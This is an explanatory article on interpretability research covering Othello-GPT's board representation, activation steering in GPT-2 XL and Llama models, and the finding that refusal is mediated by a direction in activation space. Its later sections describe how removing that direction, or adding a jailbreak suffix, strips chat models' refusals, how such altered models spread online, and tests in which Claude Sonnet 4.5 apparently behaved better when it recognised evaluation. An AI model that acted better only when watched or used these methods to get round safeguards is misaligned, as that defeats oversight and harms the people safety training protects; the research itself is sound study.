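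Whether a representation counts as linear depends on which property the researcher labels. In an analogy Wattenberg contributed to the paper, a network that computes gravity has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. This could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. A failed linear probe rules out a direction only for the property the researcher labeled, and a closely related property that would serve just as well might still have one. The Othello result therefore makes every such failure harder to interpret. Nanda took the result as moderate evidence for the general hypothesis that features are linear, but it doesn't show that all of them are.

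### Where the model uses the board

Hazineh and colleagues found that a probe can read board information that the model seems not to use. They edited the board representation one layer at a time, and the edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had almost no effect on the predicted moves, though the probes there were as accurate as in any other layer. The model had presumably already used the board to choose its move by then. A more extreme case was a one-layer model that made legal predictions about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from it, but editing that board didn't change its predictions in the expected way.

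The single-layer edits suggested that the board mattered little late in the game, but when Nanda and colleagues edited every layer, their edits still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11 after move 30. The methods probably explain most of the difference, since later layers can recover the old board from activations that a single edit leaves unchanged. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) used the same kind of all-layer addition on models trained on several sets of rules, and warned that it may push the activations too far.

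Even so, the board state explains only part of the model's late moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were right with the earliest at which the list of legal moves was right. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often right at an earlier layer than the board. Near the end, almost every empty square is a legal move, so a model can do well with cruder rules. They suggested that the model has several circuits for predicting legal moves, only some of which use the board state.

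They also found that the model has a direction for whether the latest move flipped a given disc. When they subtracted this direction for a disc that had just flipped, the average number of errors, measured against the board without that flip, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. A programmer would use such flips to update the board after each move. The model can't do this over a whole game, because it has only eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves, so it must compute the board another way.

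### A bag of heuristics

In the summer of 2024, the forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues) argued that the model tracks the board by combining many local rules, each of which is usually right, rather than by using a compact procedure.

One of their rules is roughly that if A4 has just been played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts its estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This makes sense because playing A4 often captures the discs beside it. But the rule is wrong if B4 or C4 still belongs to the player whose turn it is. In those cases the model took longer to settle on the right answer, and later layers corrected the mistake. In many games, Lin and colleagues saw the estimates for individual squares go up and down between layers, as one would expect if the model adds together many partial rules.

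They found something similar in how the model gets from the board state to legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, such as the diagonal that Nanda's neuron detected. Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that fire when any of a small group of patterns for the same move is present. They found 610 that did this almost without error, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75% of the patterns, and a looser threshold raised this to 91%.

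The causal evidence was weaker. Ablating one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average and had almost no effect on other moves. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability by 15%, so the neurons there seem to make legal moves less likely. Lin and colleagues suggested that this helps the model spread its predictions evenly, as training on random games requires. The small effects in the earlier layers fit a model with many overlapping rules, but they don't show that these neurons account for most of the model's predictions. Lin and colleagues called the post an interim report and said that they couldn't rule out a single neat algorithm running alongside the rules.

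A reader of the post doubted that a much neater algorithm was possible. When the model computes the current board, it can draw on earlier positions only from the same layer or earlier ones, where their boards are still unfinished. A neat component for calculating flips would need its own finished results from the previous move, which come too late, so the model has to rely on heuristics that are probably right. If the reader is correct, these heuristics result from the design of transformers as much as from this model's training. Lin and colleagues worried instead that the model is so large for its task that it can memorise rules that a smaller one could not.

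### Whether this amounts to a world model

The bag of heuristics is compatible with the claim that Othello-GPT has a world model, although the two are often presented as opposing views. The probes and edits show that the model represents the board and uses that representation. The bag of heuristics is a proposed account of how the model computes the representation and what it does next. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes the model as first updating the board and then predicting legal moves from it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) similarly concludes that the model has an internal world model, which explains only part of what it does.

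Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the term requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates a weak sense from a strong one. The weak sense requires only that the state of the world can be decoded from the activations. The strong sense also requires the model to use that state, apply it to new situations and keep it coherent, as one consistent picture rather than many local fragments. Probes test the weak sense. Edits test whether the model uses the state, and the boards that no legal game can reach test to some extent whether it can apply the state to new situations, but none of these methods tests coherence directly.

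In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed two tests of a model's implicit world model that don't require examining its internals. In the compression test, two different lists of moves lead to the same position, and the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the lists lead to different positions, and the model should identify the continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

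They also explained why a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random without seeing the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Random moves are illegal far more often in Othello, as the untrained network's error rate shows, but there too a network can make mostly legal moves without fully tracking the board.

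The Othello model trained on random games passed these tests and the championship model failed them. The championship model would treat a move as legal after one opening but illegal after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. Earlier probing had suggested the same difference. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong in the championship model and 1.7% in the random-game model. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that a model recovers the structure of the world to the extent that its data require it. That is plausible, but the random games were both more varied and far more numerous, so the comparison doesn't show which feature of the data matters.

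More recent tests mostly support the findings about the model trained on random games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All of them reached up to 99% accuracy when matched to board positions without labelled examples. This extends the finding beyond one small network, but it concerns the layout of the board more than who owns each square. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. It stays low but rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The top prediction is almost never illegal, so error rates based on it alone overstate how well the model follows the rules.

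In Garg's figures, Othello-GPT predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions overall, but in only 98.67% of those just after a player had to pass. The input doesn't mark passes, and a pass breaks the alternation of black and white that the model could otherwise use to tell whose turn it is. All these rates are averages over ordinary or random games, which can miss rare failures. For chess models, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a harsher test, in which an adversary chooses legal moves to make the model predict an illegal one.

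Nanda was cautious about what these results mean for large language models. He took Othello-GPT as proof that a network trained to predict the next token can form a world model, and he thought larger models would sometimes do so. But Othello is an unusually favourable case. The board contains all the information the model needs about past moves, and the only task is to predict legal moves, so representing the board is worth using up to 128 of the 512 numbers in the residual stream. A language model has many other uses for that space, and simpler methods are often available to it. For instance, it can find the square a chess piece is moving from by looking up that piece's last move in the text.

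## Steering a language model and a maze network by adding activations

Nanda edited Othello-GPT along directions he had found by training a probe on labelled boards. In the same month, March 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues showed how to get a usable direction without training anything. They ran a network on two inputs that differed in one respect, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added or subtracted the difference in later runs. They did this first with a maze-solving network and then, in May, with GPT-2 XL. Researchers call a vector used this way a steering vector.

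### The mouse and the cheese

The maze network has 3.7 million parameters and controls a mouse. It takes in a picture of the maze and gives a probability for each possible next move. An earlier team had trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so going toward the corner usually also took the mouse toward the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the corner.

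Turner and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference at a layer about halfway through:

cheese vector = a(with cheese) − a(without cheese)

They then subtracted this vector at the same layer whenever the network chose a move, and the mouse behaved roughly as if the cheese were not there.

This has to work if the mouse is standing where it stood when they computed the vector, because the subtraction then gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese, and the later layers produce the same output. The evidence therefore comes from other cases. The same vector worked when the mouse had moved to other squares, and to a large extent in other mazes too. The method also worked on several maze networks with different training. In their summary two months later, Turner and colleagues called the transfer between mazes "substantial" but didn't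 give a success rate.

They made a second vector from a maze with and without an extra path towards the top-right corner. Adding it drew the mouse to that corner, and they could apply both vectors at once without interference. But adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector had little effect, and doubling the top-right vector didn't strengthen its effect.

The cheese vector also helped the researchers find channels, at the layer where the vector worked best, that responded to the cheese's position. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. When the researchers set a single activation in one of these channels to +5.5, the mouse often went to the matching place in the maze.

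### The method in GPT-2 XL

For a language model, the two inputs are short pieces of text. The researcher picks a layer, runs the model on both texts, and saves the residual stream just before that layer. The model then runs on the user's prompt, and at the same layer the researcher changes the residual stream at position i to

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + c (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the vector from the user's prompt, aᵢ and bᵢ are the vectors from the two contrasting texts, and the coefficient c sets the strength of the change. The remaining layers run as usual. Turner and colleagues called this procedure activation addition. The contrasting texts are usually shorter than the prompt, so the change affects only a few positions. If one text has fewer tokens than the other, Turner and colleagues pad it with spaces.

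They explained the arithmetic with a toy version in which each vector is a single number instead of 1,600. The prompt is "I love dogs", the added text is " wedding", and the addition takes place just before layer 6. GPT-2 puts a marker at the start of every text, so "I love dogs" has four positions and " wedding" has two:

| Just before layer 6 | Start marker | I | love | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
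| Run on the prompt | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Run on " wedding" | −10 | 36 | | |
| Sum with c = 1 | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |
| Sum with c = 2 | −30 | 92 | 35 | 5 |

This toy version has no second text to subtract, but in practice they subtracted the activations for a space. Each token in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the start marker has the same activations in every run and cancels out of the difference.

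They tested the vector for " wedding" minus a space, added before layer 6 with a coefficient of 1, on the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". Over 100 completions, the model produced an average of 0.70 wedding-related words when they added the vector at the start of the prompt, 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end. Adding it at the end often broke the grammar. The model predicts the next word from the final position, where the vector made it favour words such as "party" and "photographer". A reader pointed out that these words make sense after " wedding" but not after "said".

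### Successes and failures

Turner and colleagues published a long list of examples, including several that didn't work. For most of the successes, they chose the best of three completions, so a typical result is a little less impressive.

| Added text minus subtracted text | Layer | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" − "Hate" | 6 | 5 | "I hate you because" continues with "you're a wonderful person" |
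| "Bush did 9/11 because" − space | 23 | 1 | Barack Obama was born in a secret CIA prison |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" − "The Eiffel Tower is in France" | 24 | 10 | Visitors go to the Vatican, to Florence or to the French Quarter |
| "I talk about weddings constantly" − "I do not talk about weddings constantly" | 20 | 4 | The text turns to weddings |
| The same pair | 20 | 100 | Broken text |
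| "Anger" − "Calm" | 20 | 2,000 | Grammatical text |
| "Love" alone | 6 | 10 | Rather unloving text |
| "Je m'appelle" − "My name is" | 6 | 5 | English about a donkey called "appell" |
| A rule to shout after the word "goose" − "I can say goose" | 10 | 7 | Broken text, and no rule |

The Eiffel Tower example was among the successes, but only two of its three completions put the visitors in Italy or the Vatican, and small changes to the wording made the vector much less effective. The vectors were good at changing a text's topic or mood but couldn't give the model a conditional instruction, as the goose example shows.

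Turner and colleagues tried for about an hour to find a vector that would make a model write in French, without success. A reader then made one for GPT-2 Small by adding 56 activation differences, taken from sentences that begin in English and end in French. The steered model produced text that looked French but made little sense. The unsteered model wasn't much better when given a French prompt, so the model's poor French may partly explain the original failure.

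A coefficient as large as 2,000 can work because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it. After such a large addition, the affected positions contain almost nothing but the steering vector, and what later layers add there is tiny by comparison. The rest of the text can still be good if the model doesn't need what was at those positions. This doesn't explain why a coefficient of 100 ruined the wedding example. The reason may be that the wedding sentences cover more of the prompt than "Anger" and "Calm" do, but Turner and colleagues said they didn't know.

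Readers also questioned the advice to subtract an opposite. One compared "Love" alone with "Love" minus "Hate", both at a coefficient of 5, without knowing which was which. He rated the first more loving 15 times and the second 12 times, and found them equally coherent. Turner replied that the advice came from early tests on other pairs, and that he had no experiment to cite.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

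Adding a long enough vector might change the text whatever the vector's direction, and at a coefficient of 10, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector is nearly ten times as long as the activations it is added to. To test this, Turner and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as the anger vector. At a coefficient of 1, they saw no change in the kind of text the model wrote. At 10, the text changed but stayed about as coherent as before and didn't turn angry. Over dozens of prompts, the random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. The anger vector's effect on the text therefore depends much more on its direction than on its length.

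To test whether the steering vector just acts like an extra word in the prompt, they took the difference between the starting vectors for "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. This made the text no angrier than usual. Vectors saved before layer 2 sometimes worked, and worked better when enlarged about 2.9 times to match the size of the normal steering vector, but still less well than vectors saved at layer 20. The layers in between must therefore add something that the words' starting vectors lack.

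They also compared the two methods by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. GPT-4 wrote one essay about the wedding industry and another about shipping. For each sentence, they divided GPT-2 XL's perplexity with the change by its perplexity without it, so a ratio below 1 means better prediction:

| Change to the run | Wedding sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| " weddings" − space, layer 16, coefficient 1 | 0.875 | 0.994 |
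| The word " weddings" in front of the sentence | 0.890 | 1.132 |

The steering vector helped with the wedding sentences and barely affected the others, while the extra word made the others 13% worse. This is good evidence that adding the vector differs from adding the word. As Turner and colleagues acknowledged, it isn't a fair test of steering against prompting, because nobody who wanted text about weddings would just put "weddings" at the front.

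Adding the vector anywhere between layers 10 and 17 improved prediction of the wedding sentences without worsening prediction of the shipping ones, but adding it before layer 9 clearly worsened prediction of the shipping sentences. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to harm performance, so Turner and colleagues thought that some of their own examples, which used larger coefficients, had probably made the model worse. A " worst" vector, which they tried on restaurant reviews, was less selective. It helped most with negative reviews, but it also improved prediction of neutral and positive ones.

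Perplexity is a limited test here because it measures how well the steered model predicts text it didn't write. A model that expects the word "wedding" everywhere will do well on an essay about weddings, so a good score is weak evidence that the model can write a good essay itself.

### What was new

Turner and colleagues claimed only to be the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to its residual stream without using an optimisation procedure to find those vectors.

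In 2022, Subramani and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small without changing the model's weights. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it made the model produce a chosen sentence. They could also change a text's sentiment by arithmetic on several such vectors. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues used optimised vectors to edit what GPT-J stated as fact. Both methods need a new search for each effect, while activation addition needs only two extra runs of the model.

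Subtracting examples to get a direction was an even older idea. In 2016, Tom White made a "smile vector" for an image generator by subtracting the average encoding of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones. White averaged many images, whereas Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts.

Steering without training is convenient, and it also helps interpretability. A vector found by optimisation might work by exploiting quirks of the network, without matching anything the model normally computes. A difference between two ordinary runs comes from the model's own activations. If adding it has the intended effect on unrelated prompts, the model probably uses something close to that direction itself. Turner and colleagues took their results as strong evidence that features are linear, though they warned that GPT-2 XL need not contain a single "wedding" direction.

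In 2023, Kenneth Li, the first author of the original Othello-GPT paper, and colleagues independently developed a similar method called inference-time intervention. It uses trained probes to decide where to apply its vectors, and dozens of examples to compute them.

### From post to preprint

One reader of the post asked whether the method traded performance for efficiency, and said a machine-learning conference would probably require a performance comparison. Later versions of the paper included one.

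The first preprint, *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, August 2023), shortened the method's name to ActAdd and measured how much time steering adds to a run. The relative increase in time stayed about the same or fell as models grew from 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The accompanying forum post, *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, claimed that the method gives broad control without harming the model's performance on unrelated tokens.

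A revised abstract went further and claimed state-of-the-art results, better than any earlier method, in making text less toxic and turning negative text positive, on models including LLaMA-3 and OPT. But *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the version for the leading machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, said in its abstract that the method does not reach the state of the art. It also added "sometimes" to the claim that steering preserves performance on other tasks.

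The reason was a set of stronger baselines. The ICLR version of *Activation Addition* compares several methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The first two columns give average toxicity scores (lower is better), and the last two give how often the model continued a film review with the opposite sentiment:

| Method | RealToxicityPrompts | Posts from /pol/ | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
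|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.127 | 0.323 | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Activation addition | 0.101 | 0.305 | 39.5% | 34.9% |
| Prompting | not tested | not tested | 26.5% | 24.6% |
| Language Model Arithmetic with a classifier | 0.090 | 0.205 | 47.1% | 45.9% |

Language Model Arithmetic, which combines the outputs of several models, did better than activation addition on all four tests and produced more fluent text. On the posts from /pol/, an online politics board, activation addition cut toxicity by only 6% and raised the perplexity of the text from 19.3 to 48.0. Activation addition beat prompting at changing the sentiment of reviews, but the text was again noticeably less fluent.

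In the new version, the researchers tested GPT-2 XL on 300,000 web documents instead of a few essays, and again found that the wedding vector improved prediction of sentences about weddings. With the best choice of layer, more than 90% of completions turned to weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. But weddings were probably an easy topic. When the researchers tried a range of single-word topics and had another language model judge the completions, relevance rose by only 5% to 25%. The two tests scored completions differently, which may account for part of the gap. In a test on 29,774 factual sentences, steering had almost no effect on the model's answers about unrelated subjects.

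In May 2026, MATS, the training programme where Rumbelow and Watkins had worked on glitch tokens, still had the uncorrected state-of-the-art claim on its website. Gavin Leech, who co-wrote Turner and colleagues' paper, links to its ICLR submission on his website, but in June 2026 he still listed the paper as a preprint.

### Averaging over many pairs

The prompts in a single pair differ in more ways than the researcher intends. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling and in the phrases they usually appear in, and the vector includes all of these differences. Turner and colleagues noted in the post that they hadn't yet tried averaging over multiple pairs. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), including Turner, did this for the chat versions of Llama 2 in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

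They used multiple-choice questions about a behaviour, such as flattering the user. Each question appeared twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the answer that doesn't. They took the difference in activations at the answer letter and averaged it over many questions:

v = (1/N) Σ (aₖ − bₖ)

where N is the number of questions. Anything that varies at random between questions, such as whether the flattering answer is A or B, should largely cancel out. They then added a positive or negative multiple of v at every position after the user's prompt, not just at a few positions near the start.

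The vectors changed the models' answers to multiple-choice questions and their open-ended replies, and added to the effects of finetuning or a system prompt. Rimsky and colleagues reported little loss of general ability. The Association for Computational Linguistics gave the work an Outstanding Paper Award, so the idea passed peer review, though in a different form and on different models.

### How reliable steering is

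In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of contrastive activation addition varied widely between individual inputs. For some behaviours, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. Part of the variation came from irrelevant features of the questions that averaging should have removed, such as which letter marked the intended answer. The vectors often still worked when prompts were reworded, but for several behaviours they failed after reasonable changes in wording.

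Hao et al. (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found steering reliable only on inputs like those used to make the vector. More examples would not solve this, since the benefit of adding them levelled off at around 80. Steering also raised perplexity, though it degraded larger models less, and adversarial inputs could reverse its effect. Soo et al. (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, built vectors with sparse autoencoders and got better results than contrastive activation addition on two Gemma 2 models, but stronger steering reduced general ability with every method they tested.

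Turner and colleagues had hoped in 2023 that steering might control properties that prompts and finetuning could not. As a practical tool, it has so far done worse than both. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues tested ways of making two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their replies. Prompting worked best, followed by finetuning and then by methods that edit activations. Steering did beat prompting on film reviews in the ICLR version, but those figures leave out fluency, which the *AxBench* score counts along with the concept and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. Gemma's instruction-tuned models also follow prompts well, which makes prompting harder to beat.

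Turner and colleagues had attempted to add a rule to a model's activations. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee et al., 2025) partly solves this problem by applying a steering vector only when the input meets a condition, such as being about hate speech. The rule is implemented as a check on the model's activations, separate from the vector. The method is therefore useful for controlling when a model refuses, but it doesn't show that one can add the rule itself to the activations.

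### Use in company laboratories

Company researchers have used steering mainly to study and test models. In *ExpertLens*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2025) examined the features that steering methods find and concluded that these features are highly interpretable to people.

In *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), researchers working with Anthropic used averaged differences in activations to find directions for traits such as flattery and a tendency to invent facts. Steering against a trait after finetuning reduced it but could also lower the model's general ability. Adding the vector for an unwanted trait during finetuning and removing it afterwards worked better. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training pushed the weights less towards it.

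Anthropic also used steering in its safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. The model often said it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on knowing it was being tested. The researchers suppressed internal representations linked to this awareness and ran the tests again, and in some of them the model misbehaved more often. Prompting can't easily suppress this awareness, because telling a model that it isn't in a test may make it more suspicious.

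## The finding that one direction governs refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse requests that they consider harmful, and the models usually do so with a stock apology. On 27 April 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in the forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that refusal depends on one direction in the residual stream. Models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it.

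The post previewed a paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which covers 13 chat models with public weights and up to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues released the paper in June and published it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year.

The researchers first looked for a more detailed mechanism, the circuit of neurons and attention heads that produces a refusal. Using activation patching and related methods, they found only a rough outline that taught them little. In hindsight, they thought this failure made sense, because finetuning seems to adjust what a model already has more than it builds new circuits. They next asked whether many different harmful requests all activate one intermediate feature that puts the model into a refusing mode.

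### Testing necessity and sufficiency

To find a candidate direction, Arditi and colleagues compared a model's average activations on harmful instructions from three public collections with its average activations on everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They then tested the direction on 128 harmless requests from Alpaca and 100 harmful requests from another collection, JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories such as fraud, malware and privacy.

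Removing the direction tests whether a model needs it to refuse harmful requests, since any refusals that remain must work some other way. The models mostly stopped refusing, though one reader of the post noticed that a few per cent of refusals remained.

Adding the direction tests whether it is enough to make a model refuse a harmless request. Arditi and colleagues added only as much of the direction as harmful requests normally produce, so the result doesn't depend on pushing the activations to an extreme. They had chosen the direction only for its effect when removed, so this test could easily have failed, but adding the direction did cause refusals. When asked for five books about machine learning, Google's Gemma 7B replied that this would be unethical because machine learning can serve malicious purposes.

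The removal and addition tests cover each other's weaknesses. Removing a direction might stop refusals just by damaging the model, and adding one might cause refusals through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. A direction that passes both tests is probably part of how the model refuses, but passing both doesn't make it the only such direction. If refusal depends on a chain of steps, blocking any step will prevent it and triggering any step may cause it.

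The result for adding the direction was not very new. As Arditi and colleagues acknowledged, Zou and colleagues had added a "harmfulness" direction to the model Vicuna 13B in 2023 and raised its refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues had used steering to change a model's multiple-choice answers about refusing, but couldn't get past its refusals in open-ended replies. The new findings were that removing the direction worked on open-ended replies and that the result was consistent across model families. Arditi and colleagues added this comparison to the post a day after publication, following a dispute about credit in the comments.

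### What the preview and the paper established

The preview used two scores. The refusal score counted replies that contained stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The safety score came from Llama Guard 2, Meta's content classifier, which labeled each reply safe or harmful. The second score is needed because a model that produced gibberish would avoid the stock phrases without answering the question, but its replies would all count as safe. If both scores fall, the model must be giving fairly coherent answers.

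This is only a crude check that the rest of the model still works. The preview did not measure general ability directly. When a reader asked for such a measure, Arditi replied that the paper would include standard tests. In the paper, removing the direction had little effect on most benchmarks but lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found the same drop, of between 3.0 and 8.3 points, in seven models, six of them newer. They also used optimisation to search for a more precise direction, and removing that one caused a drop of only 1.8 to 4.4 points. At least part of the original loss therefore came from other things mixed into the direction, as Arditi and colleagues had suspected when they wrote that a better method might find a cleaner one.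 Some loss could still be unavoidable, because questions about myths may be close to subjects that models learn to decline.

The paper also examined a known jailbreak, which gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The attacker adds a string of odd text, found by automated search, to the end of a request. The direction is strongly active while the model reads the harmful request, but the added text keeps it weak at the positions just before the reply. Random text of the same length weakens it much less. Because the researchers changed only the prompt, this supports the claim that models use the direction in ordinary operation. Arditi had described the early results in the comments on the post.

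The preview left two large questions that later work has only partly answered. Arditi and colleagues didn't know how a model computes the direction from a request, or how it turns the direction into the words of a refusal. They also made no claim about what the direction represents. They called it the refusal direction for convenience and said it might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing people could interpret.

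### More than one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues directly challenged the word "single". They looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. Given perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ, such a region, which they call a cone, contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,

where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. A cone with n = 1 is just the single direction of the original claim. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. The effect became less reliable as n grew, especially in smaller models, where many directions sampled from the larger cones had little effect.

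The directions in a five-dimensional cone could all act on the same later step, so the cone doesn't prove that there are five mechanisms. Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. In one test, Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction perpendicular to the original one, and the original direction became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition for independence: removing either direction must not change how strongly the other appears in the activations at any layer.

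They still found several directions that met this condition and affected refusal much more than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these at once had a larger effect than removing one, as expected if they belong to different mechanisms. Combining several directions found by the original averaging method did not increase the effect.

Like the optimised steering vectors of 2022, these directions may not be ones the model normally uses. Wollschläger and colleagues addressed this by showing that text added to a prompt can suppress one of their independent directions, so inputs can at least affect it. But they had to search for that text, so the test doesn't show that ordinary requests use the direction. Their searches for directions also all aimed at the same target replies, which they had produced with the original direction, and this may have limited how different the mechanisms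 could be.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used the same averaging method to study different reasons for refusing. Besides harmful requests, models decline requests that are incomplete, that need abilities the model lacks, or that treat the model as if it had a body. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 categories and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values in Gemma 2 9B were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

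Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often models refused. At higher strengths, they refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing information or politely deflecting. Part of the reason for the similar refusal rates may be that some directions overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding one also adds half as much of the other. Overlap can't explain the nearly perpendicular pairs, but Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders and found a core set of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with more specialised features.

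Removing directions separated the categories better. Without the direction for safety refusals, models almost stopped refusing harmful requests but still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more broadly. The original claim therefore holds up fairly well for the harmful requests on which Arditi and colleagues tested it, but not for refusal in general. Even for harmful requests, their direction now seems not to be the only one that works.

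### Judging harm and refusing

The original comparison was also ambiguous because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones. The average difference between the two sets could therefore reflect the model's assessment of harm, its refusal, or both. In a plot in the preview, one dimension cleanly separated the two sets. Arditi and colleagues took this as strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional, but the plot would look the same if that dimension represented harm.

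In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that models answer and harmless ones that they refuse. In three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last formatting token before the reply.

At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model answered mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. Just before the reply, they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. So the earlier activations mainly reflect whether a request is harmful, and the later ones mainly reflect whether the model will refuse it.

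These are correlations, so Zhao and colleagues also took a direction from each position and steered with it. Adding either one to a harmless request could make a model refuse. To tell them apart, they added a question to each request, such as whether it could cause harm:

| Direction added | Harmless request alone | Harmless request, then asked whether it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | "No" |
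| Harm | Tends to refuse | Tends to say yes |
| Refusal | Tends to refuse | "No" |

The result for the harm direction matters most because the model tends to agree that the request is harmful. If that direction simply triggered refusals, the model should still begin with "No". The "No" in the bottom row is harder to interpret because it could be an honest answer or the start of a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the model's judgement of harm largely intact. Finetuning models to accept harmful requests had the same effect. This fits a preliminary result that Arditi gave in the comments on the post. Models seem to learn a feature for harm before any safety training, and safety training then seems to connect that feature to refusal. A model with the refusal direction removed therefore probably still recognizes harmful requests but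 answers them.

Such a signal could serve as a safeguard. Zhao and colleagues used the harm direction to build a detector that did about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated safety model. The detector would mainly help a company that runs the model on its own computers, because people who download a model can leave the detector out.

### Uptake outside research

The change used to test whether the direction is necessary for refusal can also be made permanent in a model's weights, which is why the result spread beyond research. Two weeks after the preview, a LessWrong post described applying this change to an agent built on Llama 3 70B. Others wrote software and tutorials, and hobbyists began sharing altered models on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models.

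NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that the site listed over 6,000 models altered by this method, up from about 600 in 2024. They outnumbered models stripped of their safeguards in other ways. NPR attributed part of the growth to new tools that let non-experts use the method. Still, 6,000 is only about 0.3% of the more than 2 million public models that Hugging Face (2026) counted in 2025.

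*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* was one of the sources of altered models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identified 8,608 repositories of models whose safeguards had been weakened by any method, though its search terms also covered models for role-play. Twenty altered models complied with an average of 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The top 5% of providers accounted for more than 60% of downloads.

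There is much less evidence about what people do with these models, which run on private computers where developers can't see the requests. NPR found mainly anecdotes. Some users said they made pornography, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly build malicious services on uncensored models, but that research includes uncensored models made by any method. The models also have legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible attacks.

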